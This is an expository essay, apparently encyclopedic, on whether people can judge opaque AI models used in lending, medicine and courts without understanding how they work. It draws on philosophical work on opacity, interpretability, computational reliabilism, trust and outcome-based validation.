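# Whether people can judge if AI decisions are beneficial, safe and fair without understanding the models

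## The claim and its terms

Lenders, hospitals, courts and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) models to help decide who gets credit, treatment, bail or a job interview. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other. Some researchers, philosophers and officials hold the necessity claim, which is that people cannot judge whether a model's decisions are beneficial, trustworthy, safe or fair unless they understand how the model works. Others answer that people judge drugs, measuring instruments and human experts by their results, often without knowing much about how they work, and can judge models in the same way.

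The four properties need to be considered separately because the argument may succeed for one and fail for another. Roughly, a model is beneficial if people are better off with it than without it, trustworthy if it does what people rely on it to do, safe if it does not cause serious harm, and fair if it does not treat some people worse than others without good reason.

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) collects statements of the claim that people must understand AI models to judge their decisions, in order to dispute it. An editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* said that "opening up algorithms to interpretation is a necessary first step" for trust. Google's guidance to developers called interpretability "crucial" to trusting AI systems, and by Shen's account the US standards laboratory NIST considers explainability necessary to determine that a system is trustworthy. On fairness, Kara, writing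 for the Technical University of Munich's AI ethics institute, warns that bias in training data can go undetected when nobody can explain a system's outputs.

Officials have also made related claims that are easy to confuse with this one. In *AI in the UK*, a House of Lords committee took the view that it is "not acceptable to deploy" a system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. The committee would keep AI intelligible even if that made it somewhat less accurate, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault reported in *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble*. This is a rule about which systems to permit, and a person could support it while thinking that outsiders can judge opaque systems perfectly well. The Trump administration (2025), in its AI Action Plan, said that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a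 given output, which can make its behaviour hard to predict, and that this makes advanced AI challenging to use where lives are at stake. That is a weaker claim than saying people cannot judge a model's decisions without understanding the model.

### The argument

People who make the necessity claim seldom set out the steps. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. To judge a decision-maker, people must know how it will act in cases they have not yet seen, and on what grounds.
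2. The observed outputs of an opaque model settle neither.
3. Only an understanding of how the model works settles them.
4. People lack that understanding.

So people cannot judge the model.

Under Premise 1, people must be able to predict how a model will act and also know the grounds for its decisions. A bank's shareholders mostly care how the model will act, since bad forecasts lose money. An applicant who suspects discrimination cares about the grounds. Someone could accept the first requirement and reject the second, at least when the question is whether the model does more good than harm.

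The usual argument for premise 2 is that different internal workings can produce the same outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models may behave identically while one relies on features that hold up generally and the other on a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the available data but not elsewhere. Another argument is that people cannot check some outputs themselves. In a Built In article, the data scientist Rayid Ghani contrasts labelling images, which people can do themselves, with predicting who will be unemployed for a long time, which they cannot verify. Loan forecasts are similarly hard to check, because the lender waits years to learn whether a borrower repays and never learns whether a rejected applicant would have.

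The word "only" in premise 3 needs more support than premise 2 provides. Premise 2 rules out observed outputs as a sufficient guide, but people may have other evidence, such as the training data, the record of similar models, or what Shen describes as theoretical proofs that link a model's design to its behaviour. A defender of the argument has to show that none of these is enough, even in combination with the outputs.

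Unlike the other premises, premise 4 could be made false by research. The first three premises imply the necessity claim, and adding the fourth gives a conclusion about present models. A person can therefore accept the necessity claim and still be hopeful. The Trump administration's plan describes the problem and proposes a research programme to make progress on it.

### Why designers cannot read off the reasoning

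People can build a machine in a way that leaves them not knowing how it reaches its answers.

A lender, for example, has records of many past loans. Each record lists figures about the borrower, such as debt ratio and number of late payments, and shows whether the borrower repaid. The lender's engineers set up a neural network, made up of layers of small calculating units ("neurons") with connections between them. Each connection has a number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each figure it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the answer to the next layer. The last neuron produces a number between 0 and 1, which the lender reads as the chance of repayment.

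At first the weights are arbitrary and the forecasts are useless. The engineers feed the network the records of past borrowers and compare each forecast with what happened. A training algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would shrink the error, and adjusts the weight slightly in that direction. After many rounds, the forecasts fit the records well.

No one writes a rule such as "refuse applicants with three late payments". The engineers wrote the procedure that adjusts the weights, and that procedure and the data together determined their values. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". An engineer can open the finished model and look at every weight, but the weights have no labels. Inspecting single neurons is of limited help, since many respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human observer. Developers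 make the large general-purpose models behind chatbots by the same basic method on a much larger scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the inner workings of such models "remain poorly understood".

### Opacity

Philosophers studied this problem in computer simulations before neural networks became common. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gave the definition that most later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thought most processes in computational science were essentially opaque because they run through too many steps too quickly for any person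 or group to examine.

The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so a model can be less opaque to the engineer who built it than to a loan applicant, or opaque this year but not in ten years. It doesn't specify which elements are relevant, as Beisbart (2021) points out in *Opacity thought through*. If a simulation is divided into a few large stages, a scientist can know them all, so it is not opaque. Nobody can know every step if it is divided into single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Beisbart prefers to treat opacity as a matter of degree, where a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

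Beisbart's version fits neural networks better. The scientists behind a climate simulation chose its equations and can explain what each is for, but the simulation does too much arithmetic for them to follow. The lender's network also does too much arithmetic to follow, and nobody chose the rule it computes.

Opacity does not by itself establish the necessity claim. Humphreys mentions an old question about whether users of scientific instruments must know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. Accepting premises 1 to 3 amounts to answering yes for AI models, and that answer needs its own argument.

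### Four things one might know about a loan model

"Understanding how the model works" can mean several things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers used "interpretability" as if its meaning were settled, and he tried to separate the distinct ideas the word covered. The lender's model shows how much these ideas differ.

Suppose the lender publishes its code, its training data and the finished weights. A writer in Scientific American calls such a system a "glass box" and adds that researchers may still describe parts of it as a black box. Outsiders can repeat the training and look for gaps in the data, but publication does not show them what rule the training produced. It does not even give them what Lipton calls *algorithmic transparency*, an understanding of how the learning procedure itself behaves. Mathematicians can prove that training a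 simple linear model will settle on a single solution, but Lipton found no comparable guarantee that the procedure for training deep networks would work on a new problem.

Next, the lender might know which inputs moved a particular decision. A separate program examines the model's behaviour around one application and reports that debt ratio counted most heavily against the applicant. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account that a separate method produces after the decision. Lipton lists several forms, including plain-language text, pictures of what a model has learned, local explanations like this one, and explanation by example ("the model treats this applicant much like these earlier ones, who defaulted"). Such accounts can be useful without showing how the model computes anything. A local explanation also holds only near the case it describes. Lipton notes that changing one pixel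 can give an image model a very different map of which pixels matter, so the report on one applicant may be a poor guide to the next.

A third possibility is to step through the whole calculation. Lipton calls a model *simulatable* if a person could do this in reasonable time, given the inputs and the weights. A person could easily do it for a points system with four inputs. According to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, lenders often use a few dozen variables, while an AI model might use more than 600. A modest network with 600 inputs, two layers of 200 neurons and one output has 600 × 200 + 200 × 200 + 200 = 160,200 weights, and each requires one multiplication. At ten seconds each, a clerk would need about 445 hours, or eleven working weeks, for a single application. The clerk would then have confirmed the model's number, but would probably have no better idea why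 it was low.

The clerk does not know the mechanism, meaning what the parts of the calculation stand for and how they combine to produce the decision. The closest of Lipton's terms is *decomposability*, which requires that each input, weight and calculation have an intuitive explanation. FICO, whose scores American lenders use widely, trains credit models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. It gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. Models of this sort are the usual candidates for the label *inherently interpretable*, meaning simple enough in form that people can read how they reach each decision. Lipton is wary of the label because a linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a weight that looks meaningful can change sign when the modeller adds or removes other inputs. For example, the association between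 vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find the internal computations that cause a network's behaviour when nobody designed the network to be readable. Barez and colleagues use the term only for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them. In the loan case, researchers might find a pattern of activity that seems to track recent loss of income, suppress it, and see whether the model then approves people it had refused. If it does, they have evidence that the pattern helps cause refusals, but they may not have found other computations that lead to the same decision. Barez and colleagues count this incompleteness among the field's main limitations.

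These distinctions matter because "understanding" appears in both premise 3 and premise 4 and must mean the same thing in both. If it means knowing which inputs moved a decision, premise 4 is often false, since lenders can obtain a list of those inputs, and premise 3 looks weak, since such a list gives little information about unseen cases. If it means knowing the mechanism, premise 4 is largely true of today's large models, but premise 3 then sets a strict standard that human decision-makers do not meet either. Lipton observes that people have none of these forms of transparency and offer only explanations after the fact.

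Understanding also differs from access. *Black-box access* is the ability to run a model and see its outputs. *White-box access* is the ability to also inspect and alter its internal values. White-box access makes mechanistic research possible, but the engineer looking at 160,200 unlabelled weights has it without understanding the model. Black-box access gives more than a record of past decisions. An applicant sees one refusal, while a regulator who can run the model at will can submit thousands of invented applications, or the same application with a single entry changed. As Shen points out, a model run on identical input (including any random seed) returns identical output, and nobody can test a human loan officer this way. The plausibility of premise 2 depends partly on whether "observed outputs" means a record of past decisions or any output a regulator could get by running the model.

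### What it means to judge

The conclusion is that people *cannot judge* an opaque model, and "judge" has at least three meanings here.

In the weakest sense, people can judge a model if they have some evidence about it. Shen treats a model's trustworthiness as the probability that it will do a specified job successfully, given what one knows of its behaviour. Anything that properly raises or lowers that probability is evidence, including a year of repayment figures. Hardly anyone denies that people can judge opaque models in this sense. Even Barez and colleagues, who argue that behavioural tests are insufficient, call them essential in practice.

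More often people mean having enough evidence to act on, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose adopting the model brings a benefit *g* if it works as hoped and a harm *h* if it does not, and *p* is the probability that it works. Adoption is worthwhile on average when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*h*, or *p* > *h*/(*g* + *h*). So *p* must exceed 0.5 if the harm equals the benefit, and 0.99 if the harm is 99 times the benefit. The same test results can therefore justify using a model to rank loan advertisements but fall well short of justifying its use in an intensive care unit. Some philosophers think that averages can miss the importance of a single error. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses a later argument by Humphreys that one egregious error, such as a face-matching program naming the wrong person as a suspect, can be reason to stop calling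 the program reliable even if its success rate barely changes. Durán takes the objection seriously but thinks a defence of reliability can answer it.

The third meaning is being able to justify the verdict to other people, and what that takes depends largely on who is asking. Durán describes a forensic expert who testifies in an American federal court based on the results of a face-matching program. The rules of evidence require a method with a reliable scientific basis and known error rates, and an expert who can show a good record may meet them to an acceptable extent without being able to explain how the program compares faces. A 97% success rate might also satisfy a bank's directors, but an applicant who was refused a loan could not learn from it whether the refusal rested on a mistake in the file. Lipton argues that an explanation is useful for contesting a decision only if it gives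 reasons that someone could show to be false and there is a way to change the decision if they are.

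## Whether a record of reliability is enough for trust

Suppose the lender's network has forecast repayments well for five years, but nobody can explain how. The lender has reason to rely on it. It is less clear that anyone has reason to trust it, because many philosophers think trust involves more than expecting good results. Von Eschenbach (2021) uses such an account of trust in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* to argue that people cannot judge an opaque system trustworthy.

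Von Eschenbach argues that competence is reason enough to rely on someone, as a customer relies on a barista to get orders right, but not to trust them, because trust leaves a person open to betrayal. A trusts B to do something only if A has good reason to believe both that B is competent at it and that B would act on A's behalf. For example, an investor cares about climate change, and a broker who knows this earns the investor a good return by buying into coal power. The broker was competent and stole nothing, but the investor could reasonably feel betrayed, because how and why the broker made the money matters as well as how much. Von Eschenbach infers that nobody can judge another party trustworthy without some insight into how and why it acts.

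Opaque models fail this test no matter how well they perform. Researchers trained a network called Deep Patient on the medical records of 700,000 people, and it predicted later illness better than simpler algorithms or human judges, but the researchers do not know how. Von Eschenbach accepts that such a system may be more reliable than a person but still denies that trusting it is appropriate.

The broker example supports less than this. The investor can see from an account statement that the coal purchases went against their wishes, without knowing what the broker was thinking. Some of the "how" that matters for trust is therefore visible in behaviour, and it takes a further argument to show that the rest lies in the mechanism.

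It is also doubtful that a neural network acts on anyone's behalf. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify with goodwill, commitment or responsibility. A driver only relies on a car, and if it won't start, the driver may be annoyed but is not owed an apology. If a network has no goodwill, even a complete understanding of it would not make it fit for this sort of trust.

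Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that explainability is not necessary for the notions of trust that suit AI. It is plausibly necessary for some other notions, but Baron thinks people should not apply those to AI at all. Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* that opacity disqualifies AI systems as appropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, then defended Baron's case as stronger than Fan allows. Robertson reads Baron as claiming that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system "given a sound inductive basis". Whether people can appropriately trust such systems therefore depends largely on what makes an inductive basis sound, and on whether anyone can have one without an explanation.

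### Computational reliabilism

A good record does not always justify trust. Suppose a thousand programs each guess at random whether ten shares will rise or fall. On average, about one will get all ten right. A program that is right 95% of the time has roughly a 60% chance of doing the same. If it does, its record will be identical to the lucky program's, even though the lucky program has only an even chance of being right about the next share. Duede (2022) argues that "brute inductive considerations", meaning past reliability alone, cannot justify scientists in relying on deep learning models.

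Computational reliabilism is an attempt to explain what can justify trust in a model's results when people don't understand the model. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Jongsma applied it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). It is based on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain the process. For example, people were justified in believing what they saw long before anyone understood the retina. Durán and Jongsma argue that medical staff are likewise justified in believing that a chemotherapy dose is right if it comes from a program that reliably gives right doses.

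Durán and Formanek put the idea as a comparison of probabilities, which comes to this:

P(next results are good | the system is reliable) > P(next results are good | the system is unreliable and has been lucky)

Durán and Formanek offer four indicators for judging whether a system is reliable or has only been right by luck. The first is verification and validation, in which engineers compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or an artefact, such as a poor simplification. The third is the history of similar methods, both successful and unsuccessful, and the fourth is expert judgement.

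Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sorts a longer list into three types. The technical type covers accuracy and error rates, how engineers collected the data, and whether they tested the model on unfamiliar cases. The scientific type covers how well the model fits what people already know about its subject. The social type covers open debate, replication and testing by others. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that such practices should keep reliability open to audit and correction over time.

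The drug baricitinib provides an example of the social type. A system called BenevolentAI identified it as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then reported that it might raise the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and Durán and Pozzi recount that the team using the system became more cautious about recommending it for those patients. The scientists did not settle whether the drug raised this risk by tracing the software's steps.

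None of the indicators requires following how the model gets from input to output. A biologist has good reason to believe what a microscope shows because its makers used the laws of optics, trained users recognise what they see, and other scientists can challenge an observation. Durán thinks we can have similar reasons to believe an algorithm's output. He adds that reliability is a propensity to produce true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, so a long record is evidence of reliability but isn't the same thing.

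Durán tests the approach on a face classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained it to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" using about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they shuffled the labels at random and trained it again, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not just memorised the photographs. Durán still counts it as unreliable, because criminality depends on laws, courts and social conditions, and nothing known about these suggests that it would show in the distance between someone's eyes.

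This verdict is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. A defender of the classifier could reply that it meets this definition. Durán then has to say either that the labels do not record a real property of the faces or that the result would not hold for a wider range of people. He suspects the latter, which a test on new photographs could check. The case does show that background knowledge can justify rejecting a classifier despite its high score. It is less helpful for a task such as the lender's, where there is little theory and people may not know enough to judge whether a forecast from 600 variables is plausible.

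Even supporters of computational reliabilism are uncertain whether it does without transparency altogether. Durán and Jongsma say early in their article that it "does not require transparency" and later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. They do not explain how to combine the two positions.

Their main argument against relying on transparency is that it leads to a regress. If a separate program explains the opaque model, users need grounds to believe that program, and a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem. This is a fair warning about post-hoc explanations, but it has less force against a model simple enough to read directly. A reliabilist can also stop the regress by testing the explaining program and relying on it if it does well.

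### Shen's contract

Shen gives a more formal account of judging a model by its behaviour. People trust a model to do something in particular, which he calls a contract. The contract specifies the population of cases the model will be used on, one or more tasks that measure its behaviour on those cases, and a rule for deciding from the measurements whether the model has succeeded. For the lender, the cases might be next year's applicants. The tasks might measure forecasting error and the gap in approval rates between men and women, and the rule might require an error below 5% and a gap below two percentage points.

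The evidence comes as *behaviour certificates*, each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model will do. If an image model recognises a photograph but not a rotated copy of it, the conclusion is that it will probably get other rotated pictures wrong. Some certificates need no test run. A mathematician may be able to prove from a network's design that the order of its inputs cannot affect its answer. Shen's idea of trustworthiness as a probability then becomes

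P(S(*f*, *T*, *D*) = 1 | *B*)

where *f* is the model, *T* the tasks, *D* the cases, *S* the rule for success (1 means that the model fulfils the contract) and *B* all the certificates to hand.

Shen grades certificates on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, whether it bears on the contract, and whether people can understand it. Developers of some early medical models tested them on patients from one hospital and concluded that they would work at another. The evidence was sound, but it supported a conclusion only about the first hospital.

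Shen then asks how much access to a model people need. His scale runs from not knowing that the model exists, to knowing of it but running it only in a limited way, to running it at will, to also seeing how it works. He argues that running it at will is enough, because judging trustworthiness means estimating or inferring how the model will behave on the contract, and someone who can run it on any data and any task has the means to do that.

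The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the definition. If trustworthiness is a probability of behaving in a certain way, evidence about behaviour must be the right kind of evidence. Someone who agrees with von Eschenbach that the reasons behind an action matter in themselves would reject the definition. Shen does allow a contract to cover ethical behaviour. He admits that ethical principles can be hard to express in terms a computer could measure, but thinks people should try harder to do so.

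Shen argues from experience with software and medicine that black-box access is also *necessary*. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but for a long one they insist on tests. Shen quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". Doctors likewise want trials of a drug as well as a theory of why it should work. These examples make a good case for testing complicated systems, but they don't show that testing is always necessary. Shen concedes that internal knowledge alone can be enough when the model and the contract are both simple. For example, a loan officer using a four-line points system could predict every decision without running it.

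The claim that black-box access is sufficient is harder to defend when nobody can sample the cases in the contract. Say the lender plans to open in a country where it has never made a loan. Its engineers can run the network on any application they invent, but they cannot learn from this which applications will arrive or which borrowers would repay. Shen recognises this problem and distinguishes *estimation*, where people test the model on cases drawn from the contract itself, from *inference*, where they reason from its behaviour on substitutes. For example, the engineers might test the network on loan records from a neighbouring country and argue that borrowers in the two countries are alike.

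People can still apply the formula, since they can assign a probability on any evidence, however thin. So black-box access is still sufficient in the weakest sense of "judge". But when the stakes are high, the lender needs a probability close to 1 before it acts, and records from a neighboring country may leave the probability far below that. Running the model more often won't help if the lender doesn't know how people in the new country repay their debts.

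Shen thinks interpretability is particularly useful here, because seeing what a model has learned can reveal a fault with little or no data. Researchers found that one image model used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce, since many of the training pictures of sauce contained a spoon. That was enough to predict that the model would miss sauce without spoons and mistake spoons alone for sauce. The lender's engineers might similarly discover that their network relies on a feature of the domestic tax system. Shen thinks they would be much less reassured by finding that it relies on sensible things, because even dozens of such findings would not show that it works. So even on his account, understanding a model can provide evidence that testing doesn't, though mostly evidence against the model.

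### Reliable for which cases, and for whom

A reliability figure depends on which cases people count. Suppose the lender's network is right in 97% of 10,000 decisions. If 500 of those decisions concern self-employed applicants and the network is right about only 300 of them, its rate is 60% for that group and nearly 99% for everyone else. A self-employed applicant should care more about the 60% than the 97%. But she may also be young and live in a rural area, and the network's accuracy may be different for each of those groups. Philosophers have long raised this problem as an objection to reliabilism, since any belief belongs to many classes of belief, some more reliable than others.

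IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. Durán reports that it succeeded in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched, or came close to, the best judgement of local doctors. He concludes that an algorithm may be only "locally" reliable.

Shen's contract partly solves this problem, because it requires people to name the cases they care about before they quote a figure. But it gives no rule for choosing them, and a narrower class contains fewer cases. If the records contain only 30 young, rural, self-employed applicants, a true rate of 60% could easily be measured as anything from 43% to 77%. Knowing what the network responds to might help people decide which past cases to group together, because the network may respond quite differently to two applicants who look alike to a loan officer. Experimenters can get some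 of the same information by changing one entry in an application at a time and watching the output.

Durán and Pozzi raise a related worry, which they call "the tyranny of the few". Nobody is likely to have all the relevant indicators for a given system, so people may give too much weight to the few they have, and it remains unclear how many are enough.

People also differ in what they do with an output. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss a rescue robot that German researchers are developing for sites such as a suspected bomb laboratory. Its screen may label an object "door, 100%". A novice could conclude that the object is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system's limits would be more careful. The robot also draws a map of radiation, which its makers designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer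 who relies on it in a contaminated room may form a false belief. Schmidt and Blatt assess the reliability of the whole process that ends in a person's belief, so the same machine can be part of a reliable process for the engineer and an unreliable one for the novice.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a police chief deciding whether to send officers in behind the robot needs reasons to think it reliable, and that these reasons must be stronger when more is at stake. Classical reliabilism does not require such reasons, because it allows a belief to be justified even if nobody has checked the process behind it. Most people cannot gather the reasons themselves, so they must depend on certifiers, institutions that test such systems against public standards. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which experts produce the evidence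 of reliability and the public is entitled to an assurance that this evidence exists and meets appropriate standards.

Schmidt and Blatt argue that certifiers would need more than the ability to run the system, and that developers should give them a "construction model". This sets out the main components and how they interact, the crucial design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Without it, certifiers would have little idea where errors might come from. Schmidt and Blatt therefore conclude that computational reliabilism cannot avoid questions of transparency entirely. This is a real but limited concession to the necessity claim. A construction model of the lender's network would describe its data, layers and known weaknesses, but not what any of the 160,200 weights means, so it would fall well short of an account of the mechanism.

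### Reliable but not yet justified

Durán and Jongsma argue that an algorithm's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result but cannot by itself justify acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups accept the forecast, and both say they are putting safety first.

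*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* makes the same distinction between epistemic justification (whether the output is reliable) and moral justification (matters such as fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being). Reliability comes first because a model with unreliable outputs will almost inevitably fail on the moral questions too.

This is a good objection to the view that a high success rate is enough for trust, but a weaker argument that people must understand a model to judge its decisions. Even if the doctors knew exactly how the network computed the baby's risk, they would still have to weigh a possible infection against the side effects. Understanding would matter morally where the people affected have a right to reasons, or where the grounds of a decision are in question, as when an applicant suspects that a lender turned her down because of her ethnicity.

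### Who answers for the model

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) raises a different objection to reliabilism. In large research teams, no one can vouch for all the results. Each scientist depends on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check, and many philosophers of science hold that this dependence is acceptable only because scientists trust one another in a moral sense. Scientists can hold a colleague to account for cheating or carelessness.

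Scientists also depend on instruments they do not understand. On the view Koskinen describes, this is acceptable as long as someone understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. People who cross a bridge, for example, trust its engineers and builders. Deep networks lack anyone with that understanding, because not even their developers fully grasp how they work. Koskinen grants that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but objects that they offer grounds for reliance where science needs trust in someone accountable. She considers treating the scientist and the model together as one extended agent, but finds no version that fits both current practice and the need for accountable people.

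Uwe Peters has replied in two 2024 papers. In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, he disputes that AI-based science raises the difficulty at all. In *Living with Uncertainty*, he argues that developers can be responsible for how an opaque system processes information, and that methods for explaining AI can supply reasons that scientists can share publicly. He also points out that all empirical science involves inductive risk, so requiring full transparency before believing a model's outputs may demand more certainty than science ever provides.

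The dispute is about what a responsible person must be able to do. A developer can answer for testing a model properly, stating its limits and withdrawing it when it fails, without being able to trace how it produced any single output. But the developer may be unable to tell a colleague why the model put a particular image in a certain category. Koskinen is right that this is a loss compared with an ordinary instrument. She also worries about value judgements built into a system, such as how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer tumours. Error rates show that particular trade-off quite clearly, so scientists can argue about it without understanding how the model works.

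### Human experts are opaque too

Nobody can work out why a loan officer made a decision by examining her neurons, and Koskinen herself notes that researchers' thinking is not fully transparent even to them. Durán and Jongsma report that Zerilli and colleagues reject the idea that medical AI must meet a higher standard of transparency than people ordinarily apply to human decision-makers, along with its underlying assumption that people can effectively inspect human decisions. If a patient may trust a surgeon without knowing how the surgeon's brain works, refusing to trust a model with an equally good record looks like a double standard.

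This seems right as a reply to somewho demands the mechanism. But people draw on a great deal of other knowledge when they judge one another, so equal records don't necessarily deserve equal trust. A patient knows that the surgeon spent years in medical school and could lose their licence or be sued. Most surgeons also want their patients to live. Durán and Pozzi point out that patients expect a doctor to act in their interest as well as to know medicine, and a model has no interest in the outcome, although its maker may. Such knowledge can mislead people. Zholia Alemi's patients very probably trusted her, although she practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification.

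People also know a lot about how other people go wrong. Tired doctors miss things, and juniors hesitate to contradict seniors. Models can fail in ways that nobody checks for in a doctor, and that no one would think to look for. Koskinen describes an experiment in which Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small round patch that looks to people like a jumble of colours. When they photographed a scene containing a printed copy, image classifiers labelled the picture a toaster, whatever else was in it and whatever the angle.

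The same background knowledge affects what a test result means. When a medical student passes an exam, the examiners infer that she can handle many cases that weren't on it, because they know roughly how people arrive at right answers. A model could get the same mark by using a shortcut such as the spoons, and the inference would then fail. To be as confident in the model, the examiners would need either more varied tests or some idea of how it reached its answers.

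A hospital can test a model on far more cases than it could give a newly qualified doctor, but it knows less about which unusual cases to include than it would when testing the doctor.

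## Judging social benefit by measuring outcomes

Whether a model benefits people depends mostly on what happens when they use it. A patient who recovers has benefited even if nobody can explain the program that chose the drug. The claim that people must understand a model to judge it therefore seems less plausible for benefit than for fairness or safety. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should judge opaque models by testing them, because doctors came to trust many of their treatments that way.

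### London's argument from medicine

According to London, many people expect a diagnostic program to justify its advice from medical principles, the way they expect experts to explain themselves, because they assume medicine works like structural engineering. A structural engineer can say why a bridge needs a certain thickness of steel, because engineers know which forces act on it and can calculate their effects.

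London replies that doctors often lack such principles. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. Doctors also adjust treatments for patients who differ from those in the trials, and may not be able to say exactly what they base the changes on.

Plausible theories have also led doctors to harm people. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed cutting out as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. A similar theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. Researchers also gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk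 of lung cancer, expecting to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of those people developed cancer and died than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although somebody had a reason to expect each one to work.

London concludes that where people know little about causes, a careful test is better evidence than an explanation. He adds that even a readable model records only associations. A doctor who learns that a model links a negative cocaine test with readmission to hospital still doesn't know what to change to keep the patient out. Readability may even do harm if it leads users to mistake an association for a cause. A hospital that gives up accuracy for readability therefore risks its patients' health for an uncertain gain. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there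 is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for the risk.

He thinks a good test score alone isn't enough. In his view, regulators should limit each model to a stated use, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the range of settings where hospitals will use it, and look for when it fails. Before hospitals adopt it, researchers should compare it with standard care in a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time and measures outcomes that matter to them. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as medical practice changes.

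If London is right, premise 3 of the necessity claim is false for many medical models, because trials can settle whether a treatment helps even when nobody understands it. But the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because aspirin contains the same molecule today as it did in 1950, while developers keep changing their software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for suspicion of cancer. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. The newer version looks better, but a trial of the older version did not test it. London's demand for continued audit partly addresses this problem, but it makes performance-based validation more work than running a single trial, since someone has to decide after each update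 how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Accurate models that doctors ignore

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) accepts that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque models, but denies that it shows hospitals should always choose the more accurate model over one they can interpret.

Their main reason is that a model's accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on it. People often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. It is most common among users who are experts in the field, who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, or who find it opaque, all of which may be true of a hospital doctor. Some doctors also want something other than accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which some pathologists wanted a program only to point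 out suspicious areas for them to examine, and one said "it doesn't have to be very accurate".

Suppose a doctor working alone is right for 80% of patients, and she chooses at random when to follow a model. If an opaque model is right for 92% of patients but she follows it only half the time, she will be right for 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 80 = 86%. If an interpretable model is right for only 88% but she follows it 90% of the time, she will be right for 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 80 = 87.2%, so the less accurate model does slightly more good.

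Hatherley and colleagues raise a sound objection to choosing models by accuracy alone, though how often it applies depends on whether doctors make better use of models they can interpret, which experimenters have studied separately. The objection gives developers a reason to build interpretable models, but it is not much of an argument against judging opaque models by their results. A hospital could give the opaque model to some of its doctors and the interpretable one to others, then count how many patients each group diagnosed correctly. The people running that trial would not need to understand either model.

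The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data come in meaningful categories, as medical data often do. If she is right, hospitals can often avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability. London's argument about how to judge a model would still hold, because an interpretable model also needs a trial.

### A randomised trial with 100,000 women

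In 2022 Hatherley and colleagues pointed to a lack of evidence that even very accurate medical models had improved patients' health. A large Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), has since provided some such evidence.

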